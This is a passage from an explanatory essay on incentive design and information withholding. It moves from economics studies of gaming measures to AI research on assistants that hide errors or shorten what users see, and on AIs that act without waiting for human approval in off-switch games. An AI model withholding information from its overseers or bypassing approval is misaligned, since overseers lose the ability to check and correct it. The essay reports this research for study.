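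The conversion matters for jobs that look like a single task. A programmer who can tell twenty kinds of fault apart has, in effect, twenty tasks, and a company that sees only a test total has one measure for all of them. The conversion applies only if the agent learns the circumstances after he accepts the contract. If he knew them beforehand, he could turn down contracts that suited him badly, and the principal would face a different problem.

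The measure can also respond to effort that has no value. Holmström describes an agent with one useful activity and one that only manipulates the measure, both of which raise it equally. If each costs half the square of the effort, the agent does equal amounts of both. The best slope is again 0.5, the surplus is 0.25 out of a possible 0.5, and at a slope of 1 the surplus is zero. The loss here comes from paying for manipulation, whereas in Baker's example it comes from useful work that the agent doesn't do. An agent who dislikes manipulation does less of it, so the principal can reward him more strongly. If manipulation costs him twice as much as useful work, the best slope rises to 0.67 and the surplus to 0.33.

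Holmström gives the example of Wells Fargo, an American bank that rewarded branch managers for selling more products to existing customers and measured their results every day. As the bank tightened the targets, some managers opened accounts without customers' knowledge. These accounts counted toward the managers' bonuses but earned the bank only about $2.6 million, and it paid $185 million in penalties. Opening sham accounts was manipulation in the model's terms, because it improved the measure without serving the customer or the bank.

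### Weaker rewards, separate jobs and stricter rules

In all these models, the best reward for measured work is weaker when the measure leaves out something important, but the agent may then do less work in total. Removing a bonus leaves other incentives in place. Holmström notes that employees on fixed pay still want promotion and approval, and this ambition can distort their effort just as a bonus would if their superiors see some results more easily than others. Firms sometimes weaken this incentive too, for example by promoting people by seniority.

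Another option is to divide the work between people according to how easy it is to measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom analyse a case with two equally able workers and many small tasks. They find that the principal should never make both workers responsible for the same task, because each would then bear some of its risk. She should give all the hard-to-measure tasks to one worker, with weak incentives and a lighter load, and the rest to the other, who can have strong incentives because he has no poorly measured duties to neglect.

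Suppose two workers have the cost and value functions from the contractor example. If both do a mixture of measured and unmeasured work for a fixed wage, together they supply 4 units and produce a surplus of 4. If one instead does only measured work at a slope of 1 and the other does only unmeasured work for a fixed wage, they supply 3 and 2 units respectively, and the surplus rises to 2√6 − 0.5, or about 4.4.

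Many jobs do not divide so neatly, as Holmstrom and Milgrom admit. A worker who has to produce quickly can usually save time by taking less care, and nobody else can take that care for him. Dividing the work is even harder when the "tasks" are one agent's responses to different circumstances. A company that can't tell whether tests cover a fault can't send the covered faults to one programmer and the uncovered ones to another. The equivalence between private knowledge and multiple tasks therefore holds for the pay formula but not for every remedy.

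The principal can also limit the agent's other activities. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that a private activity, such as personal phone calls, is easier to ban than to ration. If she allows it, the agent continues until another hour of it is worth no more to him than the pay he gives up. If the slope is low, he gives up little pay, so he spends too long on it. She should allow the activity only if the time he would spend on it is worth more to him than it would be worth at work.

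Suppose an hour of work is worth 1 to the company and t hours of private calls are worth 2√t to the employee. If his pay rises by 0.8 for each hour he works, he spends about 1.6 hours on calls. They are worth 2.5 to him and displace work worth 1.6, so the company should allow them and can offer him a lower fixed salary in return. If his pay rises by only 0.4 per hour, he spends 6.25 hours on calls, which are worth 5 to him and displace work worth 6.25, so the company should ban them. Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that the rigid rules of bureaucracies can be a sensible response to work that is hard to measure, because the organization cannot rely on strong incentives.

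Ownership can also substitute for measurement. An employee with a strong incentive to produce may wear out the firm's equipment or lose its customers' goodwill, and the firm may not be able to measure the damage. If he owned the business, he would bear that loss himself, so a strong incentive would be safer. Holmstrom and Milgrom offer this as a reason fast-food franchisees keep at least 90 percent of their sales, while managers of similar company-owned restaurants typically get no explicit bonus. The arrangement suits agents who can tolerate the risk of ownership.

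Under all these contracts, the agent knows exactly how he will earn his pay. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, study contracts that keep this from him. In their model, the agent has two tasks, and only he knows which he finds easier. Under any linear contract with known weights, he concentrates too much on the easier one. Offering a choice of such contracts does not solve the problem. The principal can instead prepare two pay rules, each favouring a different task, and choose between them at random without telling the agent which applies. An agent who dislikes risk then balances his efforts so that his pay depends less on which rule is chosen. Students likewise study the whole syllabus when they have not seen the exam.

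Uncertainty about the weights exposes the agent to risk, and the principal has to compensate him for it. Ederer and colleagues prove that a transparent contract is better if the agent has no private information about his preferences, if he is not risk-averse enough to work on both tasks, or if the principal has too little to gain from balanced effort. Uncertain weights also work only if each task has some measure. They would not lead a programmer to check yen payments if he knew that none of the possible measures covered them.

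### Hiring someone who cares about the unmeasured part

The fixed-wage result relies on an agent who has no preference about how he divides his time, but real employees often have one. *Misaligned Agents* (Chaigneau and Sahuguet, 2026) argues that a firm can use those preferences and may do best to hire a manager who disagrees with it. The firm can then reward well-measured results more strongly than it could with a manager who shared its priorities.

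In this model, a manager divides a fixed resource, such as a budget, between two goals. One might be profit, which the firm measures well, and the other environmental performance, which it measures badly. As in Baker's model, only the manager sees how much each use of the money would add to true results and to measured results. The firm and the manager each have a preferred division, and each is worse off when the actual division differs from it.

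If z is the share going to profit and z_M the share the manager prefers, the manager chooses

z = z_M + (b₁P₁ − b₂P₂)/c.

Here b₁ and b₂ are the slopes for measured profit and measured environmental performance, P₁ and P₂ are the amounts that a unit of the resource would add to each measure, and c is the strength of the manager's own preference. Paying for results makes the manager use private knowledge. But the firm sets b₁ higher than b₂ because profit is the better measure, so the average division of the resource favors profit. Raising b₂ to correct this would encourage the manager to spend money on whatever improves the poor environmental measure. A manager who already favors the environment corrects the imbalance without that side effect.

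For a simple case, give the true and measured effects on each goal an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. Let true and measured effects have a correlation of 0.9 for profit and 0.1 for the environment, and let deviations be equally costly to the firm and the manager, with both cost parameters equal to 1. The paper's formulas then give these results:

| | Manager who shares the firm's preference | Manager with the best bias |
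|---|---|---|
| Preferred share for profit, relative to the firm's | 0 | −0.20 |
| Slope on measured profit | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Slope on measured environmental results | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Average share for profit, relative to the firm's | +0.13 | 0 |
| Surplus | 1.152 | 1.165 |

With the best bias, the manager's preference exactly cancels the average tilt from the pay. In this example, a fixed salary for a manager who shared the firm's preference would produce a surplus of 1. Incentive pay adds 0.152 to that, and the bias adds only another 0.013.

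Chaigneau and Sahuguet contrast their result with the weak incentives that Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend for competing tasks. The disagreement is narrower than it may appear, because the slope on profit is 0.35, compared with 0.32 for a manager who agrees with the firm, and both are well below 1. The incentives also have different purposes, since Holmstrom and Milgrom's principal wants more effort from the agent, whereas Chaigneau and Sahuguet's firm wants a manager with a fixed budget to act on information the firm lacks. That firm cannot divide the two goals between two jobs, because one person has to make the whole decision.

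A firm has no reason to hire a biased manager if the manager has no private information that matters, or if the measures are unrelated to true results or match them perfectly. In these cases the firm should hire somebody who shares its preference. The model also assumes that the firm can recognize the bias it wants when it hires. Chaigneau and Sahuguet acknowledge that this can be difficult, using hospitals as an example. Their theory implies that hospitals should hire doctors who value time spent advising patients and then pay them for short-term results, but such pay may be most attractive to doctors who already prefer the treatments that improve those results.

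## Whether monitored people neglect what is not measured

The multitask model predicts that people who are rewarded for measured work will put less effort into unmeasured work that competes with it. This is hard to test because the employer's records don't cover the unmeasured work. Researchers need a separate way to observe it, and the workers must not expect those observations to affect their pay or reputation, or they will treat the work as measured. Tests on AI agents have the same requirements.

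### Where quality fell

Hong, Hossain and colleagues came close to this ideal in *Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (2018), an experiment at five manufacturers in Fujian, China. The workers did simple jobs, such as packing clocks or pressing parts into clock mechanisms. Managers counted what each worker produced, but checked the quality of no more than 5 percent of the items and did not record who had made them. The researchers hired inspectors to check every item secretly, in a separate room or while the workers were off duty, and to count each worker's defects hour by hour. The workers did not know they were in an experiment.

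After a baseline period of a few hours, half the workers, chosen at random, received a letter offering a bonus for every item above an hourly target. The bonus came to about 40 percent of base pay. The other workers received a letter that only thanked them for their hard work. In the next round, usually the following day, the two groups swapped.

In an earlier draft of the paper, Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2015) analysed 2,272 hours of work by 126 people. The bonus raised output by about 16 percent compared with the letter of thanks, but the effect depended heavily on how the factory normally paid. Among the 64 workers on an hourly wage, output rose by 29 percent and the defect rate (defects as a share of all possible mistakes) rose from 2.4 to 3.2 percent. Among the 62 who already earned piece rates, output rose by about 4 percent and the defect rate stayed at 0.12 percent. In the published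 version, too, only hourly workers show a statistically significant loss of quality.

The draft also reports a 97 percent increase in the hourly-paid workers' defect rate, although the averages rose by only a third. The 97 percent comes from a regression on the logarithm of the defect rate. Zero has no logarithm, and about a quarter of the hours had no defects, so the researchers added one ten-millionth to every rate. An hour with one defect then counts as an enormous increase over an hour with none. The averages are a better guide to the size of the effect, but they are less certain. For all workers together, the defect rate was 1.2 percent with the letter of thanks and 1.6 percent with the bonus, a difference that is not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06).

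It is also unclear whether hourly pay explains the contrast between the two groups. The factories had chosen their own pay systems, and the piece-rate workers did different jobs from the hourly workers, with defects that were already very rare. Hong and colleagues suggest that the piece-rate workers were already producing nearly as much as they could, so the bonus could do little to change their effort.

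American nursing homes changed in a similar way when the government began to publish scores for some aspects of their care. Lu (2012), in *Multitasking, Information Disclosure, and Product Quality*, found that the published scores improved while scores for unpublished aspects got worse. Lu found no evidence that the homes had cut the resources they devoted to quality, so they had probably moved resources from the unpublished aspects to the published ones. Nobody paid the homes for good scores, but they had a financial reason to improve them because customers began to choose homes partly by the published scores. Lu could not randomly assign homes to the policy, but a general change in the quality of care would not easily explain why the two sets of scores moved in opposite directions.

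### Where the gains did not spread

Unmeasured work can also stay the same while the measured result improves. In western Kenya, the charity International Child Support offered prizes to teachers at 50 primary schools, chosen at random from 100. *Teacher Incentives* (Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer, 2010) compared these schools with the other 50 over two years. The prizes, such as suits and tea sets, were worth between 21 and 43 percent of a teacher's monthly salary and depended on the school's average result in the government's district exams. The formula gave absent pupils very low marks so that teachers would not gain by keeping weak pupils away.

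The charity also set its own exams, which did not affect the prizes, and made unannounced visits to record which teachers were at school. Pupils reported whether their teachers had set homework. The researchers could therefore see much that the prize formula left out.

In the second year, the schools with prizes scored 0.22 standard deviations higher on the formula than the comparison schools. On the government exams, the pupils who took part scored about 0.14 higher, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th to about the 56th percentile. This estimate was only marginally significant. On the charity's exams, the difference was close to zero. The prizes had no effect on teachers' attendance (about one teacher in five was absent on a given day), on homework or on the number of pupils who dropped out, but headmasters reported more exam preparation sessions.

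About two-thirds of the gain on the formula came from persuading more pupils to sit the exams. Pupils who sat them scored 38 marks out of 100 on average, and an absent pupil counted as about 13, so each extra pupil added about 25 marks to the school's total, whether or not the pupil had learned anything. The share of pupils sitting the exams rose by 7 percentage points, which added about 1.8 marks to the school average. Better answers added about 1 mark.

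These results show that the teachers put effort into what the formula rewarded and that little of the benefit reached anything else, but not that they neglected something they had been doing before. Even the finding that little of the benefit spread has a weakness, because the difference between the gains on the two sets of exams was not statistically significant. The exams also differed in format, with the government's almost entirely multiple choice and the charity's second-year exams mostly asking pupils to fill in blanks. Pupils in the prize schools improved more on multiple-choice questions, which suggests that their teachers had coached them in how to answer them.

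The charity would have had a different impression if it had relied on the teachers' own reports. In a survey, 75 percent of the teachers said they had set more homework because of the prizes, but pupils reported no difference in homework between the two groups of schools.

### Where little changed, or quality rose

In 2002, the insurer PacifiCare began paying groups of doctors in California bonuses for good results on five measures of care, such as the share of women screened for cervical cancer. An average-sized group could earn up to about $7,400 a quarter. In 2003, PacifiCare and five other insurers started a joint program that made the possible bonuses about ten times larger. *Can you get what you pay for?* (Mullen, Frank and Rosenthal, 2010) compared the Californian groups with groups in Washington and Oregon that also worked for PacifiCare but received no bonuses. The study could track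 unrewarded care because PacifiCare's performance reports covered it too.

The first program had no clear effect on the measures it rewarded. Under the larger one, cervical cancer screening rose by 3.5 percentage points in the first year and 6 in the second, relative to the northwestern groups, but breast cancer screening hardly changed. Mullen and colleagues concluded that the bonuses had neither greatly improved quality nor notably disrupted care.

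However, not all their results are reassuring. Screening for chlamydia, which carried no bonus at first, fell 5.3 percentage points behind the Northwest in the first year of the larger program. The Californian doctors' average screening rate still rose from about 15 to 20 percent between 2002 and 2003, which would have looked like an improvement without the comparison group, but the northwestern rate rose from 15 to 23 percent. After the insurers began to reward screening, the gap was no longer statistically significant.

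The study is also a weak test of the multitask model. Most of the rewarded measures barely moved, so there is no reason to expect that the bonuses diverted much effort from unrewarded work. And PacifiCare had been publishing its performance reports since 1998, so the doctors knew that others could see their unrewarded results.

*Carrots That Look Like Sticks* (Al‐Ubaydli, Andersen and colleagues, 2015) more directly challenges the prediction that workers neglect what is not measured. In its experiments, workers on a piece rate produced higher-quality work than workers on a flat wage, even though the piece rate depended only on quantity. The paper attributes this to the workers' uncertainty about how closely the employer could monitor them. An employer who pays by the piece can evidently count each worker's output, so the workers may infer that she can also check its quality.

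Suppose skipping a check saves a worker effort worth 1 but brings a penalty worth 4 if the employer finds out. Skipping is worthwhile only if she thinks the chance of discovery is below 25 percent. If the offer of a piece rate raises her estimate from 20 to 30 percent, she will stop skipping checks, even if the employer inspects nothing. The effect should fade if she learns how rarely the employer checks her work.

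### Why the results differ

The workers' beliefs about monitoring can explain much of the difference between these experiments. The Chinese workers were regular employees in jobs where managers did not trace defects to individuals, so they could infer little about inspection from a new bonus. In an earlier experiment at one of the same factories, managers could observe the quality of the work, and a bonus for quantity did not reduce quality. Hong and colleagues cite this result and a study in which the editors of an economics journal paid referees to meet a deadline. The referees became faster, and their recommendations to the editors, who knew their names, were as good as before, but their reports to the authors, who did not, became slightly shorter.

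Measured and unmeasured tasks can also be complementary. A computer system that reminds patients to come for one kind of screening could send reminders for others too. Mullen and colleagues therefore expected some unrewarded measures to improve along with the rewarded ones. They found no such benefit for chlamydia screening, and no lasting one for eye examinations of diabetic patients. They suggest that extending a reminder system takes a little effort, which the doctors had no financial reason to make. A shared tool may therefore protect unmeasured work only if it benefits that work without a further decision by the agent.

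The doctors' results do fit a narrower version of the idea, that a small reward for one kind of work may not stop people from neglecting it when other kinds pay better. Most of the rewarded measures depended on identifying patients and scheduling visits. The use of suitable asthma medication depended more on the doctors' own attention, and it fell by 8 points relative to its earlier trend even though it carried a bonus. Compared with the Northwest, however, the fall was only about 2 points and not statistically significant, so it may not have been a real effect.

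People may also care about doing good work. The hourly-paid factory workers avoided about 98 percent of possible defects even though nobody paid them for quality and managers were unlikely to trace their mistakes. The letter of thanks raised their output by 21 percent over the baseline, and their defect rate did not rise in the regression. They could evidently work faster, up to a point, without becoming more careless. Hong and colleagues also cite experiments in which workers responded to generous pay by improving quality, although their pay did not depend on quality.

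But a commitment to good work does not reliably keep people from neglecting what is not measured. Lu, in *How Do Nonprofits Respond to Quality Disclosure?*, found that nonprofit nursing homes responded to published scores just as strongly as for-profit homes, improving the disclosed aspects of care while the less disclosed ones declined.

### How large the effects are

The table compares changes in what the reward or published score covered with changes in something it left out. The factory figures compare the bonus with the letter of thanks. The Kenyan figures are from the second year, and the Californian figures are from the first year of the larger program.

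| | Covered | Change | Left out | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese factories, hourly wage | Output | +29% | Defect rate | 2.4% to 3.2% |
| Chinese factories, piece rate | Output | +4% | Defect rate | None |
| Kenyan schools | Prize formula | +0.22 standard deviations | Charity's exams | Close to zero |
| Californian doctors | Cervical cancer screening | +3.5 points | Chlamydia screening | −5.3 points |
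| US nursing homes | Published scores | Better | Unpublished scores | Worse |

People moved some of their effort toward what was measured, but far from all. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's extreme case, the contractor abandons unmeasured work for even the smallest bonus on measured work. The Chinese workers received a large bonus and still avoided nearly 97 percent of possible defects. Their behaviour is closer to the version of the model in which extra effort on measured work reduces unmeasured effort by a smaller amount.

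Whether a small loss of quality matters depends on how much a mistake costs. Assuming at most one defect per item and leaving aside the cost of the bonus, the hourly-paid workers' extra output would have been worth more than the extra defects cost the factory, as long as each defect cost less than about 17 times the value of an item. A badly packed clock is unlikely to cost that much relative to its value, but a faulty payment program could easily cost a company more.

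Losses in unmeasured work were clearest where the reward had a large effect on the measured work and workers had little reason to think anyone would trace the unmeasured work to them. Where the reward hardly changed the measured work, as with the piece-rate workers, there was little or no loss in the unmeasured work. An evaluator who finds no neglect therefore also has to check that the reward changed behaviour at all.

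The response can also take time to develop. The Kenyan schools' gain on the prize formula grew from 0.13 standard deviations in the first year to 0.22 in the second, as teachers learned how the program worked. It disappeared the year after the prizes ended. Each Chinese worker had the bonus for only six to eight hours, so the factory experiment could not show what they would have learned to neglect over a year.

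## Why an agent with private knowledge may withhold it

In Baker's model, the programmer learns whether any test covers the fault, and the company could use its money better if it learned this too. The model gives him no way to tell the company, but a real programmer could write it in his report. Whether he would depends partly on whether he and the company want the same thing, since he may gain by keeping quiet if they don't. Research on AI assistants has added cases in which the two sides want exactly the same thing and the assistant still does best by holding something back.

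### Reports that nobody can check

Suppose a programmer has inspected the payment program and knows what share θ of a maintenance budget it needs. The company considers every value of θ between 0 and 1 equally likely, and wants to spend exactly θ. The programmer would like some extra time, so he wants the company to spend θ + 0.1. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between what the company spends and what that side wants. The programmer sends a report that the company can't check, and the company then decides what to spend. Economists call such a report cheap talk, because sending it adds nothing to the programmer's loss, whether or not it is true.

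The programmer would not keep reporting exact, honest figures. If the company believed them, he would add 0.1, and if the company then subtracted 0.1 to compensate, he would add 0.2. Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, proved that in any equilibrium (a pattern of behaviour that neither side would gain by leaving) the company can learn from the report only which of several intervals θ lies in. Kono and Kandori (2021) later corrected mistakes in the proof, and the theorem still holds.

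With a bias of 0.1, the programmer can make only one distinction. Let him report "low" when θ is below some cutoff t and "high" when it is above. The company spends the average of the interval, which is t/2 after "low" and (1 + t)/2 after "high". If θ is exactly t, he must have no preference between the two reports, so the amount he wants has to lie halfway between the two amounts the company would spend:

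t + 0.1 = ½ · [t/2 + (1 + t)/2].

This gives t = 0.3, and the company spends 0.15 or 0.65. A programmer who knows that θ is 0.25 wants the company to spend 0.35. That is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so he admits that the program needs little work.

A third interval would not fit. *Lecture 4* of an MIT course (Wolitzky, 2024) derives the rule that each interval must be longer than the one below it by four times the bias, or 0.4 here. Three intervals would need a total length of at least 0 + 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2, and only 1 is available. A bias of 0.01 leaves room for seven intervals. With a bias of 0.25 or more, the report conveys nothing. A report that little work is needed is easier to believe because it goes against the programmer's interest, so the intervals are shorter at the low end.

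The vagueness hurts both sides. The company's average loss is about 0.031, compared with 0.083 if it received no report. The programmer's average loss is 0.041, but it would be only 0.01 if he could bind himself to tell the truth. The company could also do better by letting him set the budget. He would overspend by 0.1, and the company would lose no more than 0.01. This option is unavailable in the model because the company cannot commit in advance to how it will respond.

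Some conflicts of interest make an informative report of this kind impossible. Wolitzky notes that when the receiver has only two choices and the sender always wants the same one, such as approval, every equilibrium is uninformative. A coding agent that gained only from approval would report that the yen payments work whether or not they did, so the engineer should ignore the statement.

The same agent might still make a credible comparison. In one of Wolitzky's examples, a seller has two goods, and a buyer will take at most one. The seller wants a sale but does not care which good sells, so she has no reason to lie about which is better. If she tells the buyer which is better, the chance of a sale rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and the buyer is better off too. Likewise, an overseer could believe an agent about which of two alternative repairs was better, as long as the agent gained equally from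 the approval of either.

### Silence about facts that can be checked

The agent could support the yen warning by quoting the comment and giving its line number, and the engineer could check the file, so the warning is not cheap talk. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces the study of such cases to work by Grossman and by Milgrom in 1981, which assumed that people can withhold information but cannot lie about it.

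Suppose a contractor has a certified quality score for his program, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and a buyer pays a price equal to the score she expects. If no contractor showed his score, she would pay 0.5, so every contractor with a score above 0.5 would show it. Those who stayed silent would then average 0.25, so those above 0.25 would show theirs too, and the process would repeat at lower and lower scores. In the end, the buyer takes silence to mean the lowest possible score, and practically every contractor shows his. Economists call this unravelling.

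Full disclosure requires that disclosing be free and that the buyer know the contractor has something to disclose, according to lecture slides from Duke University (2025). If showing the score cost the contractor 0.1, he would withhold any score below 0.2. The withheld scores would average 0.1, which is also what a contractor with a score of 0.2 would have left after paying to show it.

The condition that the buyer knows the seller is informed matters more for AI agents. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why managers are reluctant to release information, such as earnings forecasts, that would change the firm's share price but not its future earnings. In the resulting model, investors cannot tell whether a silent manager is hiding bad news or has no news.

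Let the contractor have a score with probability 0.5, and no way to prove that he lacks one. He shows his score if it exceeds the price that the buyer pays after silence. Call that price t. Half of all contractors have no score, and their programs are worth 0.5 on average. Another 0.5t have a score below t, and theirs are worth t/2 on average. The price after silence is the average over both groups:

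t = (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5t × t/2) / (0.5 + 0.5t).

This simplifies to t² + 2t − 1 = 0, so t = √2 − 1, or about 0.41. Contractors hide scores below 0.41. About 71 percent of contractors stay silent, and 29 percent of those are concealing a score.

For any probability p that the contractor has a score, the same steps give t = √(1 − p) / (1 + √(1 − p)).

| Chance that the contractor has a score | Scores that stay hidden | Share of silent contractors who are concealing one |
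|---|---|---|
| 50% | below 0.41 | 29% |
| 90% | below 0.24 | 68% |
| 99% | below 0.09 | 90% |

As the buyer becomes surer that the contractor is informed, he hides less, and whatever silence remains is more incriminating.

In the payment job, an agent that read the warning and left it out looks the same as an agent that never opened the file. If the harness listed the files that the agent opened, even without their text, the engineer could tell the two apart. But she would also have to know that one of those files contained something worth reporting. The buyer in the model knows what a score is and that a low one is bad, and so can infer something from silence. The engineer has no reason to think about yen, so she would infer nothing from the agent's silence about it.

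### When watching the work makes an expert conform

An overseer might try to get around an agent's silence by watching what it does, but *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat, 2005) showed that this can make an expert act against his own information. In this model, no contract ties the expert's pay to results, but he wants the principal to think him able because his career depends on it.

Suppose an expert has to choose between the usual repair and an unusual one, and the usual repair is right in 70 percent of cases. Half of all experts always recognize the right repair. The other half have a hunch that is no better than a coin toss, and no expert knows which group he is in.

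If the expert follows his information, he is right 75 percent of the time. When his information favours the unusual repair, that repair is right 56 percent of the time, so the principal wants him to choose it. But suppose she sees only which repair he chooses, and never learns whether it worked. Able experts favour the unusual repair in 30 percent of cases, and other experts favour it in 50 percent. Choosing it would therefore lower her probability that he is able from 0.5 to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.5) = 0.375. He chooses the usual repair whatever he has found, to protect his reputation.

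Prat points out that the principal loses in two ways. The expert makes worse decisions, because the usual repair is right only 70 percent of the time, and his decisions no longer reveal anything about his ability, because every expert now makes the same choice. If the principal saw only whether the repair worked, the expert would want it to work and would follow his information.

This does not contradict the informativeness principle, under which a signal about the agent's action can only help the principal. In Holmstrom's model, she decides beforehand how pay will depend on the signal, and she can choose to ignore it. In Prat's model, she draws conclusions about the expert from whatever she sees, and he adjusts to those conclusions. *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation* points out that Prat's model and similar ones also leave out effort, which the principal might want to encourage.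 In older research on careers, which includes effort, an agent works harder the more the principal sees.

Whether observing an expert's actions does harm also depends on what information he has. *The wrong kind of transparency* (Prat, 2002), an earlier version of the article, gives a necessary and sufficient condition on that information. In the example, the harm occurs because able experts choose the usual repair more often than others do. If each repair were right half the time, neither choice would make the expert look more able, and he would have no reason to conform.

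The earlier version also finds that information about actions and consequences can complement each other. In the example, a principal who saw both the choice and the result would do as well as one who saw only the result, because an expert who chose the usual repair when his own information pointed to another would turn out to be wrong more often. But seeing the result does not always make it safe to watch the choice. In the model of *Costly transparency* (2012), it is never best for the principal to observe both when one state of the world is much more likely than the other.

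Being observed can also lead agents to stick to their initial positions rather than conform. *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation* considers a committee whose members discuss a decision and then vote. In private, the members pool what they know, but if outsiders can observe both the discussion and the vote, each member votes according to the information he brought to the meeting. Less able members do this even when the discussion has convinced them that they were wrong, because outsiders would see them change position.

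### Helping the overseer by showing less

All these agents stand to gain from the overseer's good opinion or from a decision that she would not make with full information. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) studies a setting without this conflict of interest. In an assistance game, a human and an AI assistant receive the same reward, but only the human knows what it depends on, so the assistant has to learn her preferences. In a partially observable assistance game, each may also see only part of what is happening.

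Emmons and colleagues call an assistant's action observation-interfering if another available action would have had the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward but given the human a more informative signal. "More informative" is meant in Blackwell's sense, so the signal she gets is a garbling of the one she could have had. Suppressing an error message counts as interference, but declining to run a test does not if the test would have used significant resources.

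If the assistant has seen nothing that the human can't work out from her own observations, it never needs to interfere with what she sees. For example, it would switch on logging to show her an installation error. By contrast, Lang and colleagues found that under RLHF, an agent can earn better feedback by hiding errors, which is a case of deceptive inflation.

When the assistant has private information, however, it may have to interfere with what the user sees. Suppose a user asks a computer for a list of the available versions of CUDA, the software that lets programs use Nvidia's graphics chips. Six versions are available, but only two work with her other software. The assistant knows which two, but it can only remove versions from the list. Installing a version that works is worth 1, and installing any other is worth 0. Her expected reward is 1/3 if she chooses at random from all six, and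 1 if the assistant removes the four that would fail. She can take the shortened list at face value, so she and the assistant don't need to agree on a code.

Removing a version counts as interference because the shortened list, taken by itself, contains less information than the full one. But if the user knows that the assistant removes exactly the versions that would fail, she can infer from the shortened list which ones work, which she could not do from the full list. Emmons and colleagues therefore also define interference for a whole policy, meaning the assistant's rule for how to act on whatever it might observe. They prove that every such game has an optimal pair of policies, one for the human and one for the assistant, in which the assistant's policy does not interfere.

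The proof relies on the fact that extra information can't hurt someone who is free to ignore it. If the assistant's policy in an optimal pair interferes, we can replace it with a more informative policy that has the same effects on the world. The human can add noise to what she now sees until it resembles what she saw before, and then act as she did before. The new pair earns the same reward without interference. This works only if the human knows the assistant's policy and adjusts to it. A user who didn't know that the assistant shortens lists might conclude that the missing versions did not exist.

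The assistant would not need to shorten the list if sending and reading a message of any length took no time or effort. Emmons and colleagues still expect the problem in practice, because reading takes time and people may not understand the message.

An assistant may also interfere with what the human sees in order to learn what she wants. Suppose a user has to choose between two computers, both built for ordinary processing. She picks the one with the processor brand she slightly prefers, so the assistant doesn't learn whether she would rather have a graphics machine, which matters much more to her than the brand. If the assistant makes one of the two look like a graphics machine, her choice reveals this, and the assistant can use that to schedule her later jobs. This is interference even at the level of the whole policy. The assistant doesn't need to interfere if she can tell it her preferences,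 or if the two have agreed that she will signal them through such choices.

The remaining incentive to withhold information comes from human error. Emmons and colleagues use a standard model in which people make more mistakes when two options are close in value. For example, a user has to choose between two settings for a command, one worth 0 and the other worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. A short summary identifies the better setting, while the full manual also gives its value. With the summary, she compares an average value of 4 with 0 and rarely chooses wrong. With the manual, she compares 1 with 0 half the time, and makes more mistakes when she does. At one level of error, her expected reward is about 3.93 with the summary and 3.86 with the manual.

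These incentives are limited because the assistant may hide something that only the human could have used. Emmons and colleagues simulated a choice among five products, each with one quality that the human sees and another that the assistant may see, and let the assistant hide products from her. When the assistant had no private information, hiding any product lowered the average reward. As it saw more, the best number of products to hide rose. When the human chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four of the five, in effect choosing for her. The simulation shows how the incentives trade off in one simple game, where an equation modelled the human's choices.

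### Acting without waiting for approval

An agent can also withhold information from a human by not letting her make the decision that the information bears on. The off-switch game, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017, is a simple model of whether an AI would let a human shut it down. The AI can act at once, switch itself off, or wait while the human decides whether to allow the action. In the original game, the human knows everything the AI knows and also knows what she wants. A helpful AI can always wait, because a rational human will stop it only when stopping is better.

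Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, let each side have private information. In their main example, a user wants to delete some files. Her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The AI has obtained code for the job. The code is equally likely to suit the old version or the new one, and only the AI knows which. Running it has these payoffs for both of them:

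| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| User has version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| User has version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Not running the code is worth 0. If the AI always waits, a user with version 1.0 refuses, because running the code has an average payoff of (3 − 5)/2 = −1. A user with version 2.0 agrees, because the average is (−1 + 5)/2 = 2. The four cases are equally likely, so the expected payoff of always waiting is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

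Suppose instead that the AI runs old-version code at once and waits only when it has new-version code. The user responds as before, which is now exactly right because she is asked only about new-version code. The expected payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75, and Garber and colleagues show that no other pair of policies does as well. Old-version code still loses 1 on version 2.0, but it now also gains 3 on version 1.0, where the user would have refused to run it. The AI therefore does better by not asking about that code, even though the user is rational and shares its goal.

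If the AI could tell the user which code it had, she could make the right choice every time, for an expected payoff of (3 + 5)/4 = 2, and the AI could always wait. Garber and colleagues prove that an AI can always wait if it can communicate everything it has observed. The same holds if the AI has observed nothing relevant beyond what the human has.

An AI may defer to a human less when it can send more messages, if it still can't communicate everything it observes. Garber and colleagues construct a game in which the AI observes one of three situations, two of them rare. With no messages, it always defers. With two possible messages, it tells the human which rare situation has occurred, and acts on its own in the common one. If each rare situation has a probability of 5 percent, the AI defers only 10 percent of the time. With a third message, it can describe every situation and can always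 defer again.

| Messages the AI can choose from | How often it waits | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 7.5 |
| Two | 10% | 9.75 |
| Three | 100% | 10.25 |

More communication never lowers the best possible payoff, but it can change which policy achieves it. In this game, the AI signals that something unusual has happened by waiting. If it also waited in the common situation, waiting would no longer distinguish the two situations, and the human would make worse decisions.

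Giving the human more information can have the same effect. In a variant of the file example, the AI always waits if the user sees only the first digit of her version number, but runs one kind of code without asking if she sees the whole number.

Garber and colleagues do not conclude that AI systems should act without approval whenever this raises the payoff. The payoff in a model may leave out things that people care about, such as keeping control, so a policy that is optimal in the model may still be undesirable. They also assume that asking does not lower the payoff, that the game has a single round and that both sides know its rules. They leave open how often such situations occur in practice. Their examples show that a shared goal and a rational human are not enough to guarantee that an AI will wait for approval.

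### When the overseer would ignore a warning

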